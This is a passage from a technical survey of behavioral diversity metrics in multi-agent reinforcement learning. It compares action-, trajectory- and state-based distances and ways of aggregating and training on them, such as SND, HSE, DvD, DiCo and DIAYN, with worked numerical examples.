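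The measured distance also depends on which agent's experience supplies the states. *RevengeBench* collects them by running the original program rather than the reconstruction, because a poor reconstruction could otherwise score well by steering the game into states where the right action is easy to guess. When neither agent is the reference, it is fair to use states from both.

McKee and colleagues pool states from all the populations they compare. They then score every population on the same states, which makes the scores easier to compare. But adding another population changes the pool and therefore every population's score, and agents may have to respond to states that only other populations reach.

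*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compares teammates by the share of states in which they choose different actions, and collects the states by pairing each teammate with a partner that acts at random. Teammates trained by reinforcement learning and teammates with hand-written rules typically disagreed in more than half of the states. The paper concludes that a learner trained only with the reinforcement-learning teammates must work out during play how the rule-based ones behave. That may be true, but the distance doesn't establish it. The same policy could be the best response to both kinds of teammate even if they disagree in most states, and a random partner creates situations that a competent one would avoid.

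Averaging can also hide one decisive choice among hundreds of routine ones. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example on a 5 × 5 grid, which an agent crosses from the top left to the bottom right in eight moves, each either right or down. Two policies zigzag close together along the diagonal and disagree in half of the states they visit. A third policy follows the edge of the grid. It disagrees with one of the zigzag policies only at the start, in 1/8 of the visits, but that choice sends it along a completely different route. Total variation therefore rates the two zigzag policies as further apart than the zigzag policy and the edge policy. KL is infinite for both pairs, so it can't rank them. All the routes earn the same reward here, but a bonus along the edge wouldn't change the ranking.

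A low enough average distance between two agents' policies can rule out a large functional difference. Suppose one agent replaces another while the partners stay the same. If the total variation distance between their action distributions averages $\delta$ over the observations in the original agent's $T$-step episodes, the replacement changes the probability of any outcome by at most $T\delta$. In 200-step episodes, an average of 0.0001 limits the change to 0.02. An average of 0.01 gives a limit of 2, which rules out nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1.

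Bettini and colleagues saw the effect of averaging in their task with two robots of different sizes. The robots needed to behave differently only while lining up with the two gaps, and SND fell during training as they learned to act alike for the rest of the episode. A tester who saw only the falling score might have concluded that the robots were losing their roles. Plotting the distance at each time step would show when the robots still behave differently.

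Observations from the same episode resemble each other, so a thousand observations from five episodes carry less information than a thousand that each come from a different episode. Bettini and colleagues warn that the states visited vary considerably between runs, and they use many runs to compensate. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020), which studies distances based on states, repeats each measurement and reports the standard deviation divided by the mean. The same check would be useful for action distances, especially when two populations have similar scores.

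### One policy, several roles

Agents with the same policy are at distance 0 by definition, but they can still do different jobs. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) placed two identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one, with recesses in the middle, so one robot had to give way. A single shared policy learned to use the robots' relative positions and speeds to decide which should give way, but this took about 300 training iterations, compared with 20 for two separate policies.

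A distance of 0 is correct for these policies, since exchanging them would change nothing. But the robots can still divide the work. To identify their roles, a tester has to look at what each robot does over an episode.

In many teams, all agents share one policy, but each agent's observation includes its own identification number. The distance between two agents then depends on whether the tester gives them the same number. It is 0 if their whole observations are identical, including the number, but may be large if each agent keeps its own number and only the rest of the observation is the same. The second version seems better for studying roles, because the number is fixed for each agent and works like part of its policy.

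Roles that agents infer from their surroundings can also be fragile. In another of the paper's tasks, the team had to get one of two robots moving as fast as possible while using little energy, so the heavier one should have stayed still. With a shared policy, both robots began to accelerate, and the difference in their speeds showed which was heavier. Noise in the observations sometimes caused the heavy robot to set off instead, but it didn't affect teams in which each robot had its own policy. The distance between the two robots' policies would distinguish these teams even when their behavior without noise would not reveal the difference.

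### Agents that swap roles

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticizes SND using its example of two agents that swap behaviors midway through an episode. If one robot pushes left (−1) and the other right (+1) until they swap, the distance between their average policies is 0.

If the tester instead compares the robots at each moment and then averages the distances, the result is 2 whether or not they swap. The paper argues that a metric tied to individual agents needs one policy per agent for the whole episode, and that only the average over time stays consistent when agents change roles. But SND's usual formula compares agents' outputs observation by observation, without first averaging each agent's behavior over time, and the paper acknowledges that computing SND at each moment removes the problem. The example is therefore a stronger argument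 against summarizing an agent by its average behavior than against SND.

### Neural Manifold Diversity

The paper's own metric, Neural Manifold Diversity (NMD), drops agent identity altogether. It is the expected distance between two behaviors drawn at random from all those in use:

$$NMD = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'\sim p(\pi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p(o)}\big[W_2(\pi(o),\pi'(o))\big]$$

where $p(\pi)$ describes how common each behavior is. "Manifold" refers to the continuous space of behaviors that the task allows.

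The metric accompanies a training method in which agents have no permanent policy of their own. When an event occurs, such as a door opening or a sensor detecting a target, a separate network generates a small adjustment to a shared policy for each agent. The adjustment stays fixed until the next event. To estimate NMD, the experimenters collect the behaviors in use across 128 parallel simulations and average the distances between all pairs. NMD equals SND when it is computed over the policies that one team is using at one moment.

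Because NMD pools simulations, it can be high even when no two teammates differ. This can happen if every team acts uniformly, but half the teams are opening a door while the others are walking to the goal. NMD also ignores which agent has which behavior, which matters only when the agents aren't interchangeable, such as when the large robot has to take the large gap. SND has the same limitation, because swapping two agents' policies leaves its average unchanged.

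The definition assumes that all behaviors use the same observations and actions, and the estimate is unbiased only if the sampled behaviors are independent. Setting NMD to an exact target during training also requires Gaussian policies with the same randomness and adjustments that shift the mean action linearly. With discrete actions, the target is met only approximately. People also have to specify in advance which events count.

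In an ablation with five training runs per task, replacing NMD with SND as the training constraint lowered the median completion rate from 96% to 85% in a navigation task and from 98% to 90% in a task where agents spread out to different targets. In a package-pushing task, the medians were almost equal, but all five runs succeeded with NMD and only three with SND. This is decent evidence that NMD is the better constraint for agents that change roles. It doesn't show that NMD better separates functional differences from superficial ones, since both metrics use the same distance between actions.

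### Large distances without consequences

Like the entropy measures, all of these distances can be large even when the difference between the actions has no effect. For example, if a vehicle has two opposing thrusters and its movement depends only on the difference between them, the commands (1, 0) and (2, 1) move it identically. Yet they are 1.41 apart, about as far as two agents with different goals in Bettini and colleagues' experiment. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of redundancy as a limitation of NMD. A football player running on the spot far from the ball is a similar case, as is the waiting cook who pushes against a counter.

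Changing the statistical distance to total variation, KL, Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein doesn't help, because the problem is that the probabilities describe actions rather than their effects. Better observations help only a little, since the thruster commands are equivalent in every state.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect in simulated football. Their method trains four policies in turn and rewards each for reaching different states from the earlier ones. In one variant, they added every player's actions to the state description. They then counted the distinct strategies among the four policies, based on the ball's route between players. Adding the actions left the count at 3.0 in a small scenario with three attackers. With eleven players, it lowered the count from 3.3 to 2.3 in a counterattack and from 2.7 to 1.0 in a corner kick, where all four policies played the same way. A larger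 team has more players whose actions don't affect the attack, and the policies could satisfy the diversity requirement by varying those actions.

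## Combining distances into one score and training on it

A team of eight agents has 28 pairwise distances. To compare teams or train on diversity, researchers have to combine these distances into one number, and every method loses information. The choice of method affects whether the score reflects duplicate agents and, when the score is part of the objective, which populations training produces.

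### The average and hierarchic social entropy

SND takes the average over all pairs of agents:

$$SND = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Bettini and colleagues modeled it on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. They prove two properties. If all agents are a distance $x$ apart, SND is $x$ for any number of agents. If $n$ agents form $c$ equally large groups, with identical agents inside each group and a distance $x$ between groups, then

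$$SND = x\,\frac{n(c-1)}{c(n-1)}$$

For two groups a distance of 1 apart, this gives 1 for two agents, 0.67 for four and 0.57 for eight, approaching 0.5 as the team grows.

Hierarchic social entropy (HSE) is an older alternative. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, proposed it because researchers could only label robot teams as homogeneous or heterogeneous, with no measure of how diverse they were. The method puts agents into the same group if their distance is at most some threshold $h$, and computes the Shannon entropy $H(h)$ of the agents' distribution over groups. At a threshold of 0, only identical agents share a group. At a high enough threshold, everyone does, and the entropy is 0. HSE adds up the entropy over all thresholds:

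$$HSE = \int_0^\infty H(h)\,dh$$

For $n$ agents that are all $x$ apart, this score equals $x\log_2 n$, so it grows with the number of distinct behaviors. Adding an exact copy of every agent leaves it unchanged, because each group still makes up the same fraction of the team.

Bettini and colleagues compared the two scores on their navigation task, training new teams for each team size. Every agent had its own goal in one experiment, while the other had two goals with half the team assigned to each.

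| Goals | Score | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | SND | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| One per agent | HSE | 1.51 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 5.21 |
| Two in total | SND | 1.49 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Two in total | HSE | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.91 |

SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81 even though every team still had agents for both goals. A lower SND in a larger team therefore doesn't mean the team has lost a role, since it may only have more agents in each role. HSE is a better guide to the number of roles, while SND measures how different a typical pair of agents is.

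SND is also low when a team has only one specialist. If ten football players are identical and the goalkeeper is a distance of 1 from each of them, SND is only 0.18, although replacing the goalkeeper with another outfield player would probably lose the match. Bettini and colleagues suggest adding up each agent's distances to the others and dividing by the total for all agents. The goalkeeper's share is then 50%, and each outfield player's is 5%.

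*When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), which measures diversity among language models, uses HSE instead of the average distance because HSE reflects how the models group together as well as how far apart they are. It also rescales HSE so that a set of completely different models scores 1 regardless of size, which makes scores easier to compare across populations of different sizes.

### Why clones can raise the average

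A more serious problem is that the average can increase when agents become copies of each other, even if the number of agents stays the same. Suppose four agents' behaviors lie on a line at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their average distance is 0.56. Now move the second agent to 0, so that it copies the first. It gets 1/3 closer to the first agent but 1/3 further from each of the other two, so the total distance increases. Moving the third agent to 1 increases it again. The agents are now at 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the average has risen to 0.67, although two of the four behaviors have disappeared.

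*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) gives a larger example with 16 points in a unit square. The average distance between points is 0.71 when they are spread over a regular grid, but reaches its maximum of 0.91 when there are four identical points in each corner.

Whether HSE has this problem depends on how it forms groups. If an agent can join a group by being close to any one member, the two pairs of clones score 1 and the evenly spread agents score 0.67. If the threshold applies to the distance between the groups' centers, both populations score 1. If it applies to the distance between the two members furthest apart, the pairs of clones score 1 and the evenly spread agents score 1.33. According to *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Balch's original version used centers, while the paper's version uses the closest members.

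Training on reward plus average distance can make a population lose a good solution. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a small decision problem with five optimal policies. Each policy makes two choices, coded as −1, 0 or 1, so it can be drawn as a point. Four of the policies are at the corners of a square and the fifth is in the center. Five agents with one policy each have an average distance of 1.93. If the agent in the center copies one in a corner, every agent still earns the full reward and the average rises to 2.05, so training would favor losing the center policy.

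### The smallest distance and the determinant

The smallest distance between any two agents reveals clones, but it ignores all the other distances. Parker-Holder and colleagues use a score that depends on all of them. They first convert each distance into a similarity,

$$k(i,j) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(i,j)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical agents and close to 0 for very different ones. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score is the determinant of the matrix $K$ that contains all these similarities. For two agents it is $1-k^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they are far apart. Geometrically, each agent corresponds to an arrow, and the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. If two arrows coincide, the box is flat and has no volume.

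With $\ell$ = 1/3, the scores for four agents on a line are:

| Positions | Average distance | Smallest distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1/2, 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Just above 0 |

The determinant correctly ranks the evenly spread agents above the two pairs of clones. But a single exact duplicate makes it 0, so three different agents and one copy score the same as four copies of one agent. Both the determinant and the smallest distance also rank four nearly identical agents above three well-separated ones and a copy.

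The determinant also depends heavily on the length scale $\ell$. The evenly spread agents score 0.18 when $\ell$ is 1/3, almost 1 when it is 0.1, and 0.000013 when it is 1. Scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same length scale.

Exact duplicates are common in population-based training, which periodically overwrites weak agents with copies of strong ones. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Piao et al., 2024) therefore replaces $K$ with $\beta K + (1-\beta)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. This multiplies the similarity between any two agents by $\beta$ but keeps each agent's similarity to itself at 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, four agents that are all far apart score 1. The score falls to 0.75 if one is a duplicate of another, 0.56 if they form two pairs of duplicates, and 0.31 if all four are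 identical.

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) makes a smaller correction. It adds 0.0001 to each diagonal entry and takes the $n$th root of the determinant to adjust for the number of items. The same four populations then score about 1, 0.12, 0.014 and 0.0014, so one duplicate still removes most of the score. The score is computed only over successful attempts, so varied failures don't count as diversity.

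### Three axioms for a diversity score

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for any score computed from the distances within a population of fixed size:

- **Monotonicity:** increasing any distance, with the others unchanged, increases the score.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with something that is not a duplicate increases the score.
- **Continuity:** the score has no sudden jumps as the distances change.

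None of the 14 existing measures they reviewed meets all three. The average fails uniqueness, as the clones show. The smallest distance and the determinant fail both monotonicity and uniqueness, as does the Vendi Score, which is also based on a similarity matrix. The determinant can rise when two agents become more alike. In one of their examples, three agents have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the determinant is 0.278. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant to 0.312.

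They then construct two measures that meet all three requirements. For each group size, one of them, MultiDimVolume, takes the largest product of pairwise distances within any group of agents of that size, and it adds up these products. A duplicate contributes nothing because any group that contains both copies has a product of 0.

Both measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm is efficient for large populations. Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider them too slow to compute for most practical uses, but many teams in multi-agent reinforcement learning are small. Ten agents form only 1,013 groups of two or more, and 20 agents form about a million, so a computer can check every group.

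A metric can satisfy the axioms and still score a population with duplicate agents above an evenly spread one. MultiDimVolume gives agents at 0, 0, 1/2 and 1 a score of 1.25, slightly more than the 1.24 it gives four evenly spread agents. This doesn't violate uniqueness, because the two populations differ in more than one agent. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also suggest a variant that adjusts each product for the number of distances in it, which gives 1.63 for the population with duplicates and 2.11 for the evenly spread one.

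More importantly, the axioms take the distances as given. If the distance between two cooks reflects only which way they walk around the kitchen, monotonicity requires the score to rise as their routes diverge. Uniqueness requires the score to rise when a cook who pushes against a counter replaces a duplicate onion carrier. A better way of combining distances can reveal duplicates, but it can't distinguish functional differences from superficial ones.

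For large teams, even the average is slow to compute, since 500 agents form 124,750 pairs. *Graph-SND* uses only some of the pairs. Sampling a tenth of them cut the time for one evaluation with 500 agents from 15.5 seconds to 1.6 seconds. Comparing each agent with nine randomly chosen others used 2,250 pairs and gave a result within 0.13% of the full average. A user can also choose the pairs deliberately, for example by comparing only robots that communicate with each other. The score may then be 0 even though robots that don't communicate behave differently.

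### Training with Diversity via Determinants

Parker-Holder and colleagues' method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), makes the determinant part of the training objective. It first represents each policy by its actions in a sample of states. With 20 states and a robot that has six motors, for example, this *behavior embedding* is a list of 120 numbers. The distances between these lists give the similarity matrix $K$, and the agents are trained together to maximize

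$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}[R_i] + \lambda \det(K)$$

where $R_i$ is the return of agent $i$, $M$ is the number of agents, and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity. For simple problems with at least $M$ optimal policies, they prove that some weight exists for which the objective is highest only if every agent has a different optimal policy. The policies are different in the sense that they choose different actions, so two optimal routes around a kitchen would count.

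Too large a weight can pull agents away from good behavior, so DvD adjusts it during training. It switches between weights of 0 and 0.5 and tracks how often the best agent's return improved after using each. Before each update, it uses these records to sample a plausible success rate for each weight, then picks the weight with the higher rate. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, favors the weight that has worked better but still tries the other occasionally.

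The clearest evidence that DvD produces useful differences comes from two simulated robots, Cheetah and Ant, which could earn reward by running forward or backward. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained populations of three and tested them in both directions. With DvD, the populations learned both directions on both robots. Without a diversity term, the Cheetah population learned to run backward but ran forward poorly, and the Ant population learned neither. The test measures diversity by what the agents can do, so a population could not pass it with a high determinant alone.

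In one exploration experiment, an agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal, which meant accepting lower rewards at first. DvD with five agents succeeded in all ten runs, while the same method without diversity got stuck at the wall. A method that rewarded average distance also got stuck, but unlike DvD it updated the agents one at a time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the determinant.

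On Humanoid, a harder walking task, the best DvD agent had a median return of 6,091 over seven runs, compared with 5,654 for five agents without the diversity term and 5,727 for a single agent. Standing still earns about 5,000. Both populations had five agents, so the difference between them suggests that the diversity term itself helped. But these are the returns of the best agent, so they don't show whether the other four learned anything different. Training with DvD also tended to take longer.

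Jiang and colleagues criticize the adaptive weight because Thompson sampling works best when each option's success rate is stable, and these rates change as the agents learn. A poor choice of weight can also do lasting damage, even if the method later abandons it. They therefore pursue reward and diversity in separate phases. One phase trains agents only for reward and stores good ones in an archive. Another takes the best agents from the archive and makes them more diverse, but adds the results to the archive only if they perform well enough. They report better performance than DvD and other baselines in simulated dogfights and robot control. The performance requirement protects the stored agents from losing reward, but an archive that ranks agents by reward alone could still fill up with similar ones.

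### Diversity Control

Diversity Control (DiCo) does not reward diversity at all. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix SND at a chosen value by scaling each agent's individual deviation, $\pi_{h,i}$, from a shared policy, $\pi_h$:

$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{SND_{des}}{\widehat{SND}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

Here $SND_{des}$ is the target and $\widehat{SND}$ is the diversity of the deviations before scaling. Suppose the shared part of two agents' policies gives a steering command of 0.2, and their deviations are +0.3 and −0.1. The deviations are 0.4 apart, so for a target of 1, DiCo multiplies them by 1/0.4 = 2.5. The commands become 0.95 and −0.05, which are 1 apart. The shared part cancels when the commands are subtracted, so only the deviations affect the distance. In practice, DiCo estimates $\widehat{SND}$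 from batches of training data, so there is some error early in training.

The same method works for any metric that doubles when all the deviations double, as HSE does. Bettini and colleagues also list the determinant of the distance matrix, but doubling the distances among $n$ agents multiplies the determinant by $2^n$, so it doesn't qualify as it stands.

The target applies to the average over observations, so the agents can be similar in some situations and different in others. Two agents that had to reach different goals differed most when they were between the goals and needed to go in opposite directions, and acted alike where both goals lay in the same direction.

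A higher SND target sometimes led to much better strategies. In a game of tag, two chasers trained without a constraint reached an SND of 0.3, and both ran after the evader. With SND set to 0.6, they nearly doubled their reward. One chased while the other went around an obstacle to cut off the escape, or they trapped the evader in a corner. In a task where four agents push a package from inside it, the agents learned fastest with low SND targets of 0 and 0.1, because they all needed to push the same way.

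In their paper on SND, Bettini and colleagues used DiCo to train four rowers, two on each side of a boat, who could not tell which side they were on. Each rower applied a force between −1 and +1, and the two sides had to push in opposite directions to turn the boat. The best solution is therefore two pairs of identical rowers, with a distance of 2 between the pairs, which gives an SND of 1.33. Setting the target SND to 1.33 gave the best reward and faster learning than no constraint, while targets of 0.5 and 2 did worse.

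The rowing task suits SND unusually well. For four forces between −1 and +1, the highest possible average distance is also 1.33, and the rowers can reach it only by splitting into two identical pairs, one at each extreme. This target therefore fixes most of the solution, and the reward only has to determine which rowers belong to which pair. No forces that the rowers can apply would meet a target of 2, so the policies can reach that score only through commands outside the allowed range or differences in randomness.

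### Why a fixed score is not evidence of useful roles

Bettini and colleagues also used DiCo to train two agents with the same goal, so their best policies were identical. The measured SND still matched every target. At moderate targets, the agents behaved similarly near the goal and differently far from it, where the difference did less harm. At a target of 1, only one agent reached the goal. It is therefore impossible to tell from an SND of 1 alone whether the agents have useful roles or are getting in each other's way.

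Agents can also meet the target without behaving differently. If the allowed commands run from −1 to +1, the simulator treats commands of 3 and 5 as +1. The policies are a distance of 2 apart, but the agents do the same thing. Bettini and colleagues added a penalty for commands outside the range to stop agents from bypassing the constraint this way.

Reward can't correct a diversity target that is too high either. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which extends DiCo to agents that change roles, proves that its method removes any part of a reward-driven update that would change the diversity score.

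The paper's teams also completed their tasks about equally often across diversity targets that differed by a factor of roughly 100. The paper presents this as a strength, since the user doesn't have to choose the target precisely. But it also means much of the diversity at the high end made no difference to task completion. A team may need some minimum amount of diversity, and anything above that may be superficial.

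Comparing rewards at different targets is more informative than the score itself. In the game of tag, reward nearly doubled when the target rose from 0.3 to 0.6, and recordings showed the chasers doing different jobs, which is evidence that they had developed useful roles. But some of the benefit may have come from better exploration during training. A swap test on the trained agents would show whether they still depend on their differences.

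### Tuning the target by reward

Choosing the target usually means training a separate team at each of several values. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Jerath, 2026) instead adjusts the target during a single training run. Its method, ADiCo, varies the target slightly in a regular wave and measures the average return over 200 episodes after each round of training. It moves the center of the wave up if returns tend to be higher when the target is higher, and down if they tend to be lower.

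The tests of ADiCo used three agents. In a navigation task, the target settled at an SND of about 1.2 to 1.3 with three goals, 0.8 with two, and nearly 0 with one. With three goals, it reached the same range from starting points of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a task where the agents balance a package on a platform, the target stayed low, while teams with no constraint became more diverse as their reward fell. ADiCo did about as well as the best of nine fixed targets, each of which needed a training run as long as ADiCo's.

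A tuned SND is better evidence than a preset one because it depends on the returns. The navigation results also fit the expected roles. With two goals, two of the three agents share a goal, so only two of the three pairs should differ. If those pairs are as far apart as in the three-goal task, SND should be about 0.80 to 0.87, close to what ADiCo found.

The method can still settle on the wrong target. Patel and Jerath note that returns also change for reasons unrelated to diversity, such as ordinary learning, and that the search may stop at a target that is better only than nearby ones. If returns are the same over a wide range of targets, nothing moves ADiCo toward the low end, and the team may keep differences it doesn't need. ADiCo also sets only one number for the whole team, so it can't specify one goalkeeper and ten similar outfield players.

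## Distances between trajectories and visited states

Several researchers measure diversity by the results of actions instead of the actions themselves. Some compare whole *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions in an episode. Others compare only the states that agents reach. These measures can ignore some differences in actions that have no effect, but a difference in the states agents reach may still be irrelevant to the task.

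### Trajectory Diversity

*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) seeks a varied pool of partners for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner not met in training and without further learning. Its score, TrajeDi, is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' distributions over trajectories. This divergence is highest when an observer could always tell from a single episode which agent produced it.

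Small differences are enough to reach that maximum. Suppose two deterministic agents would choose the same actions at 99 of 100 steps and different actions at the other one. They never produce the same trajectory, so the divergence is 1 bit, the same as for agents that differ at every step. Lupu and colleagues warn about this problem in games with many nearly identical optimal policies. TrajeDi therefore has a setting $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for how much of the episode to consider at each step $t$:

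$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau) = \prod_{t'} \pi_i(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}$$

$$JSD_\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log\frac{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\bar\delta_t$ is the average of $\delta_{i,t}$ over the $n$ agents. With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts fully and the score is the divergence between whole trajectories. With $\gamma = 0$, only the current step counts, and the two agents in the example score 0.01 bits. Values in between give nearby steps more weight than distant ones. This weighting only works if the agents act somewhat randomly, because if one agent never takes an action that the other takes, the product is 0 for any $\gamma$ above 0 and the score goes back to 1 bit.

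TrajeDi is computed over whole episodes, but it still compares actions. A trajectory's probability depends on the agent's choices and the environment's responses, but the environment's part is the same for every agent, so it cancels out of the ratio of two agents' trajectory probabilities. If one cook pushes against the counter once while waiting for soup and another stands still, the whole-trajectory score is a full bit.

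Lupu and colleagues add the score to the rewards of a pool of agents during training, and train one more agent as a common best response to the pool. They tested this in a game in which one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Rows 1 and 2 both pay the full reward of 1 with column 1, and each of the other eight rows pays it with its own column. They trained 50 pools of two agents with TrajeDi. The common best responses settled on column 1 and one of its two rows, and they scored perfectly with best responses from other runs. Agents trained alone, or with pools that had no diversity bonus, also scored perfectly with their own partners but only slightly better than chance with partners from other runs.

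Rows 1 and 2 give the same payoff with every column, so the difference between them is superficial. It was still useful in training, because the convention that includes these rows is the only one in which two agents can choose different rows and share a best response. The bonus steered training to that convention. In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied TrajeDi to the card game Hanabi, where it also improved scores when separately trained agents played together.

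In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) use trajectories to train policies one after another. Their method, RSPO, treats an episode as new if the earlier policies would have been unlikely to choose its actions. New episodes earn the task reward, while the rest earn only a bonus for unlikely actions. Because this bonus may overemphasize changes in action that a viewer wouldn't notice, as they acknowledge, they offer a second bonus for rewards that a model trained on an earlier policy fails to predict. The second bonus is closer to measuring functional differences, but the model may also mispredict ordinary rewards in unfamiliar situations.

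### State occupancy

The *state occupancy* of a policy is the distribution of states that it visits over an episode:

$$q_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Comparing occupancies removes some superficial differences that affect action measures. The interchangeable thruster commands lead to the same states, as do standing still and pushing against a counter, so choosing one over the other adds nothing to the distance.

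As with action distances, a small enough distance between two policies' occupancies limits how much their rewards can differ, if the reward depends only on the state. The limit is again weak for long episodes in which a single step decides the reward.

Occupancy ignores the order in which states are visited. A cook who circles the kitchen clockwise and one who circles it counterclockwise may spend the same amount of time as each other in every position. If the state records only position, their occupancies are then identical, even though the two cooks would block each other in a narrow corridor. Adding the direction of movement or several recent positions to the state would distinguish them.

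A more basic limitation is that total variation doesn't measure how far apart the states are. If two policies visit no states in common, their distance is 1 whether they pass through neighboring cells or opposite ends of a building.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Occupancies are hard to calculate for a robot with dozens of joints, so many researchers train a classifier instead. Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), the 2018 method of Eysenbach and colleagues, is the best-known example. It trains one network to perform several *skills*, which are policies selected by a label $z$. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a label at random, and the agent keeps it until the end. A classifier $q$ looks at each state and guesses the label. There is no task reward, and the agent instead receives

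$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the label. With eight equally likely skills, a correct and certain classifier gives a reward of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits per step. A classifier that can only guess gives 0. On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between label and state.

With eight skills, the mutual information can't exceed 3 bits, however much the skills differ. A four-legged robot can reach this maximum by standing still and holding one leg at a slightly different angle for each skill, provided the classifier can distinguish the angles. Running in eight different directions can't score higher, and is much harder to learn.

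Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference in states could make skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They therefore also rewarded each skill for acting randomly, so that skills had to visit states far apart to remain distinguishable. They proved that in a simple grid world the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills. On simulated robots, their method, DIAYN, produced running, hopping and flipping without task rewards.

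In later experiments, the remedy was often not enough. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN with continuous labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned to take different postures in place. On both Ant and the two-legged Cheetah, DIAYN's skills ended up closer to their starting states than a random policy did. In a test where Cheetah had to jump hurdles, the skills became less useful as skill training continued. Park and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which favors predictable states because they are easier for the classifier to identify.

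*Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) gives a related explanation. An agent earns the highest reward in states that the classifier already associates with its skill. In a state that no skill has visited, all labels are about equally likely, so the reward is near 0. Once the skills are distinguishable, the agent has little reason to explore. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes the same criticism of the metric itself, with an example of two skill sets that have equal mutual information although one explores much better.

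### Rewarding distance traveled

Park and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), rewards skills for traveling far. It learns a map $\phi$ from states to points in a smaller space, and treats each label $z$ as a direction in that space. The objective is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\| \le \|x-y\|$$

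where $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states. The agent earns more by moving further in its assigned direction on the map. The constraint prevents the map from exaggerating distances, so the agent can't turn a small change in leg angle into a long journey. On Ant, LSD learned to run in almost every direction. It also covered more ground than six earlier methods, including versions that received hand-picked features.

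Skills that take an agent far can still resemble each other. When LSD used labels with three to five dimensions, some skills moved the agent in the same direction as others, because the ground has only two dimensions. Park and colleagues also show that every skill can collapse into one behavior if the labels don't average to zero, because the agent can then earn a positive average reward by going to the same distant state whatever its label. They avoid this by centering the labels.

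LSD also depends on straight-line distance between states, which means little when the states are camera images. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses the minimum number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall are then far apart if the way around is long. In tests against 11 earlier methods on five simulated environments, only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from camera images. In all five later tasks tested, a controller that could only choose among METRA's finished skills earned the best or nearly the best reward.

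This is better evidence of useful diversity than coverage alone, but most of the tasks involved reaching places, which favors skills that move the agent around. METRA's distance also has to be the same in both directions, so it uses the smaller of the two step counts. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, the two states count as at most one step apart.

### Distance between states

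Skill discovery normally starts without a task, but Fu and colleagues apply the idea of distance to policies that must also earn a reward. They begin with the 5 × 5 grid, where total variation between actions is larger for two similar zigzag paths than for a zigzag path and the edge path. TrajeDi's whole-trajectory setting can't rank these pairs, because both have the maximum divergence. Under occupancy measures, the edge path is equally far from a path that stays near the same edge and one that stays away from it, because it shares no intermediate cells with either.

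Fu and colleagues propose pairing the states that two policies visit and averaging a cost based on the distance within each pair:

$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\rho}\big[g(d(s,s'))\big]$$

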